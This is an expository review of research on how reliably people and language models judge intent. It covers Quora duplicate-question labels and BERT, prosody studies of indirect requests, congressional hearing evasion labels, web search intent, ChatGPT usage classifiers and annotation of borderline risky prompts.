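Le, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Quora Question Pair Dataset for Question Similarity Task*, looked for false duplicates among pairs labelled "duplicate" that BERT classified as different and in which the names of people, places or organisations didn't match. In one such pair, one question is about getting a McDonald's franchise and the other is about getting a franchise from INOX, a cinema chain. Five crowd workers relabelled the suspect pairs without seeing Quora's labels, and their majority overturned 150 of the first 182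 labels and 709 of 852 in two later batches. These were the most suspicious pairs in the data, so the rate doesn't apply to the rest. The first 150 make up only about 1% of the pairs labelled "duplicate" in the portion they searched. Le and colleagues also chose workers who had agreed with the majority in a trial, which probably made the verdicts somewhat more uniform.

The labels may not be to blame, because the workers were barely trained. They saw twenty examples, while the models had 364,000, and Nangia and Bowman call their figures a conservative estimate. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argue that such comparisons are often unfair to people, who get little training and sometimes low pay, while models can exploit quirks of a dataset that people have no way to notice. One of their examples is another of Nangia and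 Bowman's nine tests, which used the same training procedure.

However, the workers scored 93.6% on that test, which asked them to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so 20 examples were evidently enough training for that task. Brief training therefore can't fully explain the 80.4% score on Quora. It seems to lower scores most when the instructions don't explain what the labels mean and workers have to infer it from examples.

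When all five workers agreed on a pair, their answer contradicted Quora's label about one time in ten. Carelessness would rarely cause this. If each worker independently departed from the labels on 30% of pairs, five workers who agreed would contradict the label only 1.4% of the time. Ordinary readers must see most of the contradicted pairs in the same way, and Quora's labellers must have either seen them differently or labelled them by mistake. Workers who all agreed contradicted the Microsoft corpus's labels at almost the same rate, but BERT scored slightly below the workers on the unanimous pairs there. On Quora's unanimous pairs, it still scored three points above them.

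### Learning the labels without learning to judge intent

BERT's advantage came from the number of examples. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned it on only 1,000 Quora pairs, it scored 77.8%, below the workers. It scored 82.2% with 5,000 pairs and 89.3% with the full training set. Some of that improvement must have come from BERT learning to compare questions at all. But English speakers don't need thousands of examples to understand "same intent", and much of what BERT learned after the first few thousand was probably specific to Quora, such as how much extra detail one question could have before Quora's labellers judged the intent different.

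Quora's labels may partly reflect something other than meaning. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, predicted the labels without reading the questions. For each pair, they used only how often each question appears in the dataset and how many other questions were paired with both. This gave the right label 79.6% of the time on a test set where guessing would give 50%. On the Microsoft corpus, the same method was right 66.7% of the time, barely better than the 66.5% from always choosing the more common label. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is the non-duplicate pairs that Quora added, because a "related question" brought in to fill out the data might appear only once or twice.

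A model given only the text can pick up this pattern too. Zhang and colleagues trained an older kind of neural network on the Quora pairs and then had it score each question paired with itself. The scores should all have been about equally high, but the network tended to give lower scores to questions that had appeared only once in the data. It had apparently learned which questions were usually labeled "not duplicate" and scored them lower even when they were paired with themselves. BERT, a stronger model, may or may not have used the same shortcut.

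Word order doesn't seem to matter much for predicting the labels either. Sharma and colleagues' best model added up numerical representations of the words in each question, and it scored 83.4% on their own test split. Such a model represents "Do dogs chase cats?" and "Do cats chase dogs?" identically.

These habits matter when a model is used outside the dataset. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) reports a test of Quora-trained models on all possible pairs of questions, nearly all of which are unrelated. When the best model was set to find 20% of the duplicates, only 8.2% of the pairs it flagged counted as correct. That figure is too low, because the test assumed that unlabeled pairs were different, and a hand check of 100 supposed errors found some real duplicates. Even after correcting for this, no more than about a third of the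 flagged pairs would be right. The models often flagged pairs of unrelated questions that people would reject at a glance.

So BERT's 89.3% shows that it predicted Quora's labels better than five briefly trained people could, but not that it was better at judging intent. The labels were the only standard, and the people had to guess what that standard was. Where a label was wrong, a model could score higher by repeating the error. In one Quora pair, the first question compares temperatures in the Sahara with those in the Gobi Desert, and the second compares them with those in Dasht-e Kavir, a desert in Iran. The label is "duplicate", and Le and colleagues found that BERT agreed, which they attributed to its training on noisy data. Another pair has the same structure, comparing life in Edgware with life in Islington and then with life in Enfield, but its label is "not duplicate".

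Learning from many labels can also help a model overcome individual labeling errors. BERT rejected the McDonald's pair despite its label, and the crowd workers in Le and colleagues' study mostly agreed with BERT and the name-matching rule rather than with Quora's labels. But labels like these probably limit how well any model can score. HyperAI's *Question Answering On Quora Question Pairs* lists several later models, some far larger, at 90.1% to 90.4%, barely a point above BERT.

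Testing whether people or models are better at judging if two questions have the same intent would require a standard that neither helped create. Quora was unusually well placed to provide one because, for each pair of questions, it could have shown each asker the best answers to the other person's question and asked whether those answered their own.

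## "My office is really hot": deciding whether a remark is a request

Quora's labellers had to guess what strangers wanted to know, and nobody could check their guesses with the strangers. In some experiments on indirect requests, the experimenters avoid this problem by telling speakers what to mean, recording them, and then asking listeners what the speakers meant. They can then check whether the listeners are right, as well as whether they agree. Intent here means the action the speaker wants. Someone who says "My office is really hot" may just be complaining, or may want the hearer to turn on the air conditioning.

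People often make requests indirectly. *The Role of Prosody in Disambiguating English Indirect Requests* (Trott, Reed and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which 80% to 97% of the requests that English speakers produced for researchers were indirect in some way. Estimates for natural American speech range from 46% to 79%.

### How a hearer gets to the request

Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1975) deals with hints, irony and other cases in which a speaker means something different from what the sentence means. For requests, his explanation of how hearers cope relies on the conditions that a proper request has to meet. *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025), a university handout, lists them for passing the salt: the hearer is able to pass it, the speaker wants the hearer to pass it, the sentence is about something the hearer will do, and saying it counts as an attempt to get the hearer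 to do it. "Can you pass the salt?" asks about the first of these conditions. In shortened form, the hearer can reason like this:

1. The speaker has asked whether I can pass the salt.
2. The speaker is presumably being cooperative, so the question has some point.
3. The point can't be to find out whether I'm able to, since that's obvious to both of us.
4. But my being able to pass the salt is a condition for asking me to pass it.
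5. We're at dinner, where people often want salt.
6. So, unless there's a better explanation, the speaker is asking me to pass it.

Hardly anyone thinks this through at the table, and the account doesn't require them to. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) points out that the request can depend logically on the literal question without the hearer having to work out the question first.

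Convention also makes requests much easier for the hearer to recognise. Clark distinguishes two kinds. A convention of means makes it normal in English to request something by asking whether the hearer can do it. A convention of form favours some wordings over others. "Can you pass the salt?" is idiomatic, "Are you able to pass the salt?" is less so, and a question that starts "Is it the case that you at present have the ability" isn't idiomatic at all, though all three ask about the same thing.

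No such convention applies to "My office is really hot." The remark mentions neither the hearer nor an action, so the hearer has to decide whether the speaker wants something and, if so, what. Turning on the air conditioning, opening a window and moving the meeting would all help.

"Turn on the air conditioning" and "My office is really hot" can have the same intent, despite having almost no meaning in common. But only the command specifies which action the speaker wants, which makes sameness harder to judge. If the person who made the remark would have been just as happy with an open window, the two requests share a purpose (a cooler room) more clearly than an action.

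One sentence can also carry two intents. In Clark's example, a parent who asks "Haven't you forgotten to clean your room?" may be both telling the child to clean it now and scolding the child for not having done it. "Please clean your room" makes the same request without the scolding. A judge who has to label the pair "same" or "different" would need instructions specifying which intent counts.

A speaker who makes a request by asking a question may also want the literal question answered. When someone says "Can you tell me the square root of 10?" to a person who has been reading from an open table of square roots, the question about ability is only there to be polite. Clark calls the literal question *pro forma* in this case. He calls it serious when the listener is in an armchair with a newspaper, because the speaker then means something like "tell me if you can". "Tell me the square root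 of 10" would be a fair rewrite for the person with the table, but would drop part of what the speaker is asking the newspaper reader.

### What merchants said on the phone

Clark tested these ideas on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. A woman phoned 950 businesses around San Francisco, asked each a single question and wrote down the reply. Every question was meant to get a piece of information, such as the closing time. Clark took a "yes" or "no" as a sign that the merchant thought the literal question was meant seriously. If the merchant gave the information, they had evidently understood the request.

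| Caller's question | Answered yes or no only | Answered yes or no and gave the information | Gave the information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could you tell me what time you close tonight? | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Do you close before seven tonight? | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| I was wondering whether you close before seven tonight? | 3% | 60% | 37% |
| Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5 (or $6)? | 22% | 31% | 46% |
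| Can you tell me what the interest is …? | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Are you able to tell me what the interest is …? | 4% | 30% | 64% |

The remaining few percent are misunderstandings and other replies that didn't fit. Each closing-time question went to 30 merchants, the whiskey question to 100 liquor merchants, and each question about savings account interest to 50 bank clerks.

The two phrasings in the bank calls, "can you" and "are you able to", are close to synonyms, and most judges would surely accept one as a rewrite of the other. Nearly all the clerks gave the interest rate in either case, so they understood what the caller wanted. But about twice as many answered the literal question when the caller said "are you able to", presumably because a caller who avoids the usual wording seems to mean something by it. A rewrite can therefore preserve both the literal meaning and the request but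 still change how people respond.

Hearers don't always take words literally, even when they reply to them. When the caller asked "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?", seven merchants answered the literal question before giving the time. Six of them said yes, although someone who doesn't mind should say no. Clark prefers the explanation that they were answering "Will you tell me?" instead.

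The whiskey question divided people most. Of the 99 merchants whose replies could be classified, 77 gave the price and 22 said only "yes" or "no". Two of these merchants picked at random would have treated the question the same way about 65% of the time. A bare "yes" or "no" was a reasonable answer, because someone with six dollars to spend might ask exactly that question.

The success rates are generally high. Even with the unconventional questions, 78% to 97% of the merchants whose replies fit the scheme gave the caller the information she wanted. But she wanted it in every call, so a merchant who gives closing times to anyone who mentions closing would have a perfect score. To test whether people can tell a request from a plain question, we also need cases where the speaker isn't requesting anything.

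### The same sentence, recorded twice

In *Prosodic cues signal the intent of potential indirect requests* (Trott, Reed and colleagues, 2019), five speakers recorded 12 sentences, six questions like "Can you open that window?" and six remarks like "My soup is cold". They said each sentence twice, once as a request and once as a literal question or statement. The words were identical, so only prosody (the pitch, rhythm and loudness of the speech) could distinguish the two versions.

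The 78 listeners heard both versions of a sentence in a row and chose the one meant as a request. They did better than chance for every speaker, and mostly found the "Can you" sentences easier. Trott and colleagues also trained a classifier on seven measurements of each recording: its duration, the average and variability of its loudness, and the average, range, variability and overall slope of its pitch. The classifier identified the speaker's intent 74% of the time on recordings left out of its training.

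Choosing between two recordings is easier than judging a single remark in conversation, as Trott and colleagues acknowledge. A listener who hears both versions knows that exactly one is a request and can compare them, whereas a waiter hears "My soup is cold" only once. The paired design also hides the listener's assumptions. Someone who takes every "Can you" sentence for a request will ignore tone of voice when hearing only one, but has to use it to choose between two.

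The 2022 study therefore used single recordings, and Trott and colleagues registered their plans in advance. They first showed the 12 sentences in writing to 78 people, who called the "Can you" sentences requests 91% of the time and the remarks 16% of the time. Then 18 new speakers recorded both versions of every sentence, and 81 students each heard 108 recordings and said whether each one was a request.

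The students were right about 55% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. They heard a request in 58% of the recordings meant as requests and in 48% of the others, a difference that is statistically significant but very small. Their answers depended much more on the form of the sentence than on what the speaker meant. They called 69% of the "Can you" recordings requests, but only 39% of the remarks.

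The classifier reached 65% on these recordings, which shows that they contained more information than the students used, so the students' errors weren't all the speakers' fault. This doesn't make the classifier a better judge of intent in general, because it had learned from hundreds of recordings labeled with the correct answers, and its measurements were adjusted to each speaker's usual voice, while the students got no feedback.

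The written test shows that judges can agree without being right. The 91% and 16% imply a Fleiss's kappa of at least 0.56 among the readers, about as high as in many of the paraphrase studies. If we used their majority verdicts as reference labels for the recordings, we would label every "Can you" sentence a request and every remark a non-request. Exactly half of these labels would be wrong, because the speakers recorded each sentence both ways.

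The 55% result is artificial because the experiment made both meanings equally common. Outside the laboratory, people who say "Can you open that window?" nearly always want it open, so a reader who assumes this will nearly always be right. Trott and colleagues presume that everyday success is higher than 55%. The figure measures how well people do when they can't rely on the usual meaning of the words.

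### Is there a requesting tone of voice?

*Prosody and speech act interpretation* (Ruytenbeek, Bergen and Trott, 2022) repeated the experiments in French. Fourteen speakers recorded themselves at home, and 80 listeners judged single recordings. The listeners were right 61% of the time, clearly better than the American students, and a classifier reached 76%.

One possible reason is that the French speakers had a situation in mind. They imagined a friend with a broken arm, who might not be able to open the window, before saying "Tu peux ouvrir la fenêtre ?" ("Can you open the window?") as a question, and they imagined feeling too warm before saying it as a request. The American speakers in 2022 had no such details. It may be easier to sound as if you want the window open when you have a reason in mind. But the French listeners could also replay the recordings and had read an explanation of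 how one sentence can have two meanings, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

A later study, *Do prosodic cues convey intent directly or through contrastive marking?* (Ruytenbeek and Trott, 2025), compared two views of how the voice conveys intent. On the direct view, something like a requesting tone of voice signals a request whatever the sentence. On the contrastive view, an unusual tone signals only that the speaker doesn't mean what people usually mean by those words, and the listener has to infer what the speaker does mean.

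Testing the direct view against the contrastive view required sentences with different usual meanings. In a written test, 320 people judged sentences in four French constructions that can serve as either a question or a request. They called sentences like "Tu peux porter cette valise ?" ("Can you carry this suitcase?") requests 94% of the time, and sentences without the "can", like "Tu portes cette valise ?", 56% of the time. When the sentences also had *est-ce que*, a phrase that marks a question, the figures were 98% with "can" and 30% without it. If the direct view is right, a given feature of the voice should have the same effect in all four constructions, whereas if the contrastive view is right, its effect should depend on the construction.

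Both views were partly right. Listeners were more likely to hear a question when the pitch rose over the sentence, whichever construction the speaker used. The effects of average pitch and duration depended on whether the sentence contained "can" or *est-ce que*. The evidence that speakers used pitch slope consistently was weaker, and the effect narrowly missed significance after Ruytenbeek and Trott corrected for the number of tests.

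Neither kind of cue helped the 280 listeners much. They were right 54% of the time, and the classifier 58%. In each single-recording study half the recordings were requests, so kappa between the listeners and the speakers' assigned intents is simply twice the accuracy minus one:

| Study | Recordings | Listeners' task | Listeners right | Kappa with assigned intent | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
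| English, 2019 | 120 | choose between two | above chance | – | 74% |
| English, 2022 | 432 | judge one | 55% | 0.10 | 65% |
| French, 2022 | 336 | judge one | 61% | 0.23 | 76% |
| French, 2025 | about 380 | judge one | 54% | 0.08 | 58% |

All these kappas are far below anything the paraphrase studies reported, but they measure agreement with the speaker, which is a more demanding test. The words again mattered more than the voice. In the 2025 study, listeners heard a request in 89% of the recordings with "can" and 40% of those without. That 49-point gap is about six times as large as the gap between recordings meant as requests and those meant as questions.

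Individual listeners in that study scored from 35% to 85%. Each judged only 48 test recordings, so by luck alone the scores of 280 people would range from roughly 30% to 70%. A score of 85% is well outside that range, and listeners averaged only 60% on the clearest speaker's recordings, so at least one listener was probably skilled at this. If a few people can do it, screening judges might be worthwhile, but a team would need recordings whose intent it already knew.

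We should be a little careful about calling these intents "known", because the experimenters told the speakers what to mean. The speakers didn't really want a window open. People who do want one open may signal the request more clearly, or may not bother to signal it when the situation already makes it clear. None of these studies settles whether real requests differ in these ways.

### People and models with the situation in front of them

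An obvious objection to these experiments is that they present sentences without context, while in ordinary life the hearer usually knows who is speaking to whom and what each of them can do about the problem. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The elevator is out of order." When a janitor says this while pointing someone who can't fix the elevator to the stairs, it's a suggestion to walk. When a customer says it to the building's facility manager, who can fix the elevator, it's a demand for repair.

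Whether a remark is a request also depends on what the speaker knows. A colleague who says "My office is really hot" probably isn't asking you to turn on the air conditioning if you both know it broke this morning, but might be if only you know. Trott and colleagues name gesture, the situation and the speaker's likely knowledge as cues that listeners can normally use, but their experiment removed all three.

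Koo and colleagues presented remarks in context. They wrote 120 pairs of short Korean scenes. Both scenes in a pair end with the same utterance, used directly in one and indirectly in the other. For example, "It's nice outside" is information when a wife getting ready to go out has asked about the weather, but a suggestion when she says it to a husband who has been on the sofa all day. A third of the pairs involved hints like this one, and the rest involved indirect promises or expressions of feeling such as praise. Fifty-two people and 12 language models picked which of four options described what the speaker was doing.

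| | All scenes | Direct | Indirect | Hints at an action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 75% | 80% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72% | 69% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 85% | 58% | 38% |
| Mistral-large | 70% | 84% | 56% | 38% |

Guessing would give 25%, so people did far better here than the listeners who had only a voice to judge by. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since one test was spoken and the other written, in different languages and with different options. But the context probably accounts for much of the improvement.

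Most of the models did well on direct speech and badly on indirect speech, as you'd expect from a system that tends to take words literally. Their overall scores hide this bias. Claude 3 Opus was the only model that, like people, did better on indirect speech than on direct speech. To recognise that one sentence has different intents in two scenes, a judge has to get both scenes right. The published scores imply that people did this for between 55% and 75% of the pairs, and GPT-4 for between 43% and 58%.

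These models date from late 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so they may well have closed the gap with people. The human scores are less likely to be out of date. Hints at an action were the hardest kind of indirect speech for people and for nearly all the models, and people missed more than a quarter of them even when the situation was spelled out.

The "correct" answers in Koo and colleagues' test are what the researchers had in mind when they wrote the scenes, and there is no real speaker who could confirm them. In one scene, a member of staff tells customers queuing outside a restaurant, "It's sold out." The researchers' answer is that the speaker is suggesting the customers go somewhere else. All 52 people and all 12 models chose "providing information" instead. Koo and colleagues count these responses as failures, and explain that factual statements are hard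 to recognise as hints. But when every reader rejects a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the readers. On Clark's account, the speaker could be doing both things at once, but the test allowed only one answer. By contrast, when a speaker pointed at the air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognised a request.

### What is left when the request is typed

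So the complaint about bare sentences is largely fair. People who know the situation do much better than people who don't, so the 55% figure is not good evidence that people can't tell when someone is asking for something.

But a typed message to an AI system can come with almost as little context as the sentences in the experiments. It has no voice or pointing, and both the system and an annotator judging whether two such messages have the same intent may know nothing about where the person is or what they already know. People don't seem to adjust for this. According to studies that Trott and colleagues cite, speakers keep making indirect requests to robots even when the robots plainly can't understand them.

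People normally write to a chatbot because they want something, and the listeners didn't have that context. Someone who types "My code crashes when I open a large file" is very unlikely to be making conversation. That mostly settles whether the remark is a request, but not what is being requested. The person may want an explanation, a corrected program or just a way to open this one file. The voice experiments didn't test whether listeners could tell what was being requested, since they only had to answer "yes" or "no". This matters more for judging rewrites, because a judge who is sure that both messages are requests still has to decide whether they request the same thing.

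"Can you" may also be a weaker sign of a request when the listener is an AI system rather than a person. Clark argued that hearers take the literal question more seriously when its answer isn't obvious. Everyone knows that a dinner guest can pass the salt, but many users don't know whether a given system can edit a video or read handwriting. "Can you read handwriting?" could be a real question about what the system can do, or the start of a request to transcribe a letter. Even among the 12 English sentences, readers were less sure that "Can you play the piano?" was a request than the other "Can you" sentences. Anyone who tests a system by rewriting "Can you edit this video?" as "Edit this video" and expecting the same reply is assuming that the user already knew the answer.

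More context would help, and it's often available in the earlier messages of a conversation. Annotators should see those messages whenever the system did. The recording experiments also suggest a way to check the annotators' accuracy. A research team could give people goals and let them type requests in their own words. Annotators could then say what each person wanted, and the team could compare their answers with the assigned goals rather than only with other annotators' answers.

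## Hearings, web searches and risky prompts: readers inferring a purpose

Listeners in the experiments on indirect requests only had to decide whether a speaker wanted something done, but people who judge requests often have to work out what someone wanted, and sometimes why. Researchers have asked readers to do this with testimony to the US Congress, web searches, chatbot messages, and prompts that might be dangerous. In the search studies, they also asked the searchers themselves what they had wanted.

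### Was the witness dodging the question?

In *Did they answer?*, Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021) studied replies rather than requests, but they separated what a speaker did from the intention behind it. They took the first 50 questions and replies from each of 20 single-witness congressional hearings from 2013 to 2019. Between three and seven crowd workers labelled each reply. The workers first chose whether the witness answered the question, shifted to a different one (or answered only part of it), or said they couldn't answer. They then labelled the intent of an answer as direct or an attempt to sway opinion, of a shift as correcting a faulty question or dodging it, and of a claim to be unable to answer as honest or lying.

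In one exchange, a congressman asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, whether the company adjusted its algorithms to deal with people interested in violence. Zuckerberg replied, "Sorry. Could you repeat that?" Two annotators agreed he was saying he couldn't answer, but one thought he was being honest and the other thought he was lying to gain time.

Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.652 on what the witness did and 0.376 on the witness's intent. The first figure is just below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, and the second is far below it. Annotators disagreed on the full label (act and intent together) for 53.5% of the replies, even though Ferracane and colleagues ignored labels that only one person chose.

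The judgments of act and intent are more closely linked than the two figures suggest. The intents annotators could choose from depended on the act they had chosen, so some of the disagreement about intent probably started as disagreement about the act. The most common split was between a direct answer and a dodge, which differ in both act and intent. It was nearly twice as common as the split between correcting a question and dodging it, where annotators agree on the act and disagree only about the intent.

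To test whether people see deceit in witnesses they dislike, Ferracane and colleagues had annotators rate their feelings toward the witness after every five exchanges. These ratings were only weakly linked to the intent labels. The correlation ratio was 0.34, which means the two share about 12% of their variation (0.34 squared). Annotators with similar feelings agreed with each other only slightly more than annotators in general.

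One reason is that feelings have little effect on how annotators judge some replies. When a politician asked a witness whether he had spoken to a company's chief executive immediately, the witness said, "We shut down the app. We demanded—". All six annotators called this a dodge, including two who felt positively about him. Annotators' feelings also changed during the hearings. Of those who labelled more than one batch, 59% changed their rating, and one explained that after a particular remark "I got a different attitude towards him". Since annotators gave their ratings after labelling, some may have disliked a witness because they had just judged that he was dodging.

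Ferracane and colleagues trained a model to predict the full set of labels that annotators would give a reply, and adding the annotators' feelings to its input still raised its F1 score from 57.6 to 60.5. The words of a reply were more useful for identifying its act than its intent. "Yes" was typical of direct answers, but replies labelled "honest" and replies labelled "lying" had the same typical features, such as "not" and question marks.

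### What searchers said they wanted

Nobody asked the witnesses what they had intended, and a witness who was stalling would have been unlikely to admit it. People who search the web usually have less reason to hide what they want. In *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*, Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013) had 11 scientists and PhD students label their own Google searches, normally within two days of making them. Four members of the research team then labelled the same 605 searches from the text alone, with at least two of them labelling each search. Verberne and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for each of the labelling form's seven parts, both between two team members and between a team member and the searcher.

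| What the label records | Two outsiders | Outsider and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| How much the right result depends on place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| How much the right result depends on time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Form wanted (image, video, map, text or other) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Type of action | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| How specific the results should be | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| How much the authority of the source matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |

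"Type of action" comes from Andrei Broder's 2002 scheme for classifying web searches. A search is informational if the person wants to read about something, navigational if they want to reach a particular site, and transactional if they want to do something there, such as download a file. Broder warned that inferring intent from a search is "usually a wild guess", and a kappa of 0.09 supports his warning.

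Outsiders identified the topic and the importance of place moderately well, but little else. The figures for time are the most worrying, because two outsiders agreed with each other fairly often (0.48) but seldom with the searcher (0.14). A researcher with only the first number would think the labels were usable. The outsiders evidently made the same guesses from the same words, which held few clues. Only 2 of the 90 searches that people marked as highly time-sensitive contained a word about time, and none of the 33 searches for images, such as "photosynthesis", contained a word like "picture".

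Some kinds of search are easier to recognise. Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012), in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, had crowd workers label 49,919 searches from a German web portal, with two workers on each, and more than one label allowed per search. They reported how often both workers chose a label and how often at least one did. From those two figures we can work out an approximate kappa, using the two workers' pooled labels to estimate chance agreement:

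| Type of search | Both workers chose it | At least one chose it | Implied kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 27% | 42% | 0.67 |
| Local | 9% | 26% | 0.41 |
| Commercial | 19% | 46% | 0.38 |
| Transactional | 11% | 39% | 0.25 |

The workers were probably right about most of the navigational searches, because users' clicks support their labels. Among searches where at least 90% of clicks went to the first result, 81% had been labeled "navigational" by both workers and only 5% by neither. Readers know that someone who types a company's name usually wants the company's site.

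Lewandowski and colleagues also surveyed 549 people who had just made one of these searches. They concluded that the searchers' own labels weren't satisfactory either, and that neither group had understood the categories well despite detailed instructions. This makes the low kappas in Verberne and colleagues' study harder to interpret. A person can know exactly what they want without knowing whether it counts as "transactional", so some of the mismatches may be the searcher's mistake and not the outsider's. The survey also asked people to describe the perfect result in their own words, as a check on their other answers. Such a description is probably a better record of intent than a chosen category, though someone then has to decide whether a given result fits it.

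### Asking, doing and expressing

Messages to a chatbot are usually longer than searches and should give readers more evidence of the user's purpose. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by topic, by whether they concerned work, and by whether the user was asking, doing or expressing. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), who reused these labels in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, describe asking as wanting information or advice, doing as wanting the system to produce something such as a translation or code, and expressing as sharing feelings or opinions without clearly requesting anything. These three labels describe the action the user wants, while the work label is closer to describing why the user wants it.

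Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's commentary on the study, agreement among the human annotators was 0.46 on topic and only 0.13 on interaction quality. Thoughtful Technologist also argues that the work label can't distinguish someone learning to program in Python to change careers from someone learning it for fun. Both might send the same message, and then even a careful reader couldn't tell them apart.

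Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, later checked the three intent labels in more detail. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, had a model label them, and compared 194 of its labels with hand-assigned labels. F1 was 84 for asking and 77 for doing. For expressing, recall was 78% but precision was only 35%, so about two thirds of the conversations the model labeled expressing had a different hand label.

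Errors of this size can change a study's findings. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that expressive conversations grew to roughly a fifth or more of the total in every country. If the precision and recall from the check held across the collection, a measured share of 20% would mean a true share of 0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78, or about 9%. The 194 items may not be typical of the collection, and the growth could be real even if the level is too high, but I would not rely on the reported figure of a fifth without a larger check.

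The category is hard to apply partly because people often do two things at once. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that a user may disclose a health worry while asking for something. That user has two intents, like Clark's parent, who scolds and makes a request in one sentence, but the scheme allows only one label.

Here too, agreement is higher for labels of subject matter. Ma and colleagues compared a model's labels with a person's on 100 conversations about Australia, sorted into ten domains such as housing and immigration, and found a kappa of 0.715.

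### One sentence for what the user wants

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, let readers describe intents in their own words. Their dataset, AIMS, uses prompts from WildGuardMix, an earlier collection in which each prompt was labelled as harmful or not. They trained three small models on part of that collection and kept prompts from the rest that the models rated, on average, 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Most of these prompts were adversarial, meaning they were written to disguise a request, for example as fiction or research.

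Six university students described the intent of each prompt in one sentence and rated its harm on a four-point scale. They saw only the prompt and spent a median of 57 seconds on each one. The instructions told them to identify what information or output the user was trying to obtain, which this report calls the action wanted, and not to guess at motives beyond what the text supported.

Ferrao and colleagues reduced the students' four ratings to "safe" and "harmful", and agreement (kappa) was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that at least two students labelled. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the original scale. Students could also flag prompts as too ambiguous to label, and 11% of the annotations were removed, mostly because of these flags. Agreement across all the prompts they saw would probably have been lower.

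The students' labels matched WildGuardMix's for 72% of the prompts. Another 15% were harmful according to the students but safe according to WildGuardMix, and 12% were the reverse. Ferrao and colleagues chose borderline prompts, so this doesn't mean that 28% of WildGuardMix is wrong. There is some evidence that the students' labels are better. When the researchers trained the same model on the same prompts, its average F1 score was 80.0 with WildGuardMix's labels, 81.1 with the students' labels, and 82.2 with the students' labels and intent sentences.

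Ferrao and colleagues compared the intent sentences by using a program to turn each one into a list of numbers, then measuring how closely the lists pointed in the same direction. On this measure, cosine similarity, 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Two students' sentences for the same prompt averaged 0.62, while sentences by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 0.50 against the students'. The gap suggests that the model often misjudged the prompt's purpose, but it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models. The measure is also crude, since "Get ways to insult someone" and "Get ways to praise someone" would probably score as fairly similar even though their intents differ.

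A smaller check in the same study tests more directly whether people can recognise the same intent. Ferrao and colleagues took 100 prompts, each with one intent sentence from a student and one from a model, and asked a domain expert and a second person to rate the match between the two sentences as "good", "decent" or "bad". Although the raters had the prompt and both intents in plain words, they gave the same rating only 66% of the time (kappa 0.48), and agreed on whether the match was bad 80% of the time (kappa 0.60).

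They also tested Google's Gemma-3-27B as a model judge, a language model that decides whether two texts meet a stated criterion. The judge agreed with the expert on 74% of the pairs (kappa 0.48) and with the second person on 66% (0.32). Of the 50 pairs it called bad matches, the expert rejected 36 and the second person 29. An earlier, stricter instruction had made the judge reject correct paraphrases because their wording differed from the student's.

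### From what to why

In the hearings and the searches, agreement is lower on what someone was trying to achieve than on what they said or asked about. AIMS can't confirm this pattern, because its instructions kept the students away from motives. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, outsiders did badly at judging whether a searcher wanted a picture of photosynthesis or an article about it, even though that question is about what the searcher wanted, not why.

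How much of the answer is in the words may better predict whether readers agree. A search for restaurants shows its topic and suggests that place matters, while a witness's "I don't know" looks the same whether or not it's true. Purposes are harder to judge mainly because people seldom state them. When someone writes "I need this for my sister's wedding", readers should easily agree on the purpose if they believe it.

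The risky prompts are difficult to judge because the reader has to decide whether to believe the writer. One prompt presents its writer as a civil engineer who wants the safest way to "eradicate a massive, antique infrastructure". Whether it is harmful depends on whether the writer really is an engineer. The student labelled it "harmful", but every model that Ferrao and colleagues compared labelled it safe and described it as a request for a demolition guide. Ferrao and colleagues concede that the models' answer is not obviously wrong.

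### Mistakes, missing context and differences of reading

Some of the disagreement in all these studies must be error. Workers misread instructions, and 57 seconds isn't long to judge a prompt written to mislead. Showing annotators the same items again a few weeks later would give a rough idea of how much is error, since a person who contradicts their own earlier label has probably made a mistake rather than found a deep ambiguity.

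Missing context explains much more of the difficulty in judging what a search was for. The searcher knew whether they wanted a picture, so there was a right answer, but the outsiders had no access to it. Better training wouldn't have helped them much, though seeing what the searcher clicked next might have helped.

The hearings are different because the annotators had the question, the reply and a summary of the hearing, and had passed a qualifying test. Annotators who chose opposite labels sometimes quoted the same words in support. When a witness said of some emails, "We have never said we would not provide those," one annotator took it as a factual answer and another as an evasion. Ferracane and colleagues call such readings equally valid. That seems right if "valid" means that the evidence supports either one. But the witness presumably knew whether he was evading the question, and if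 he was, the first annotator's reading was reasonable but wrong.

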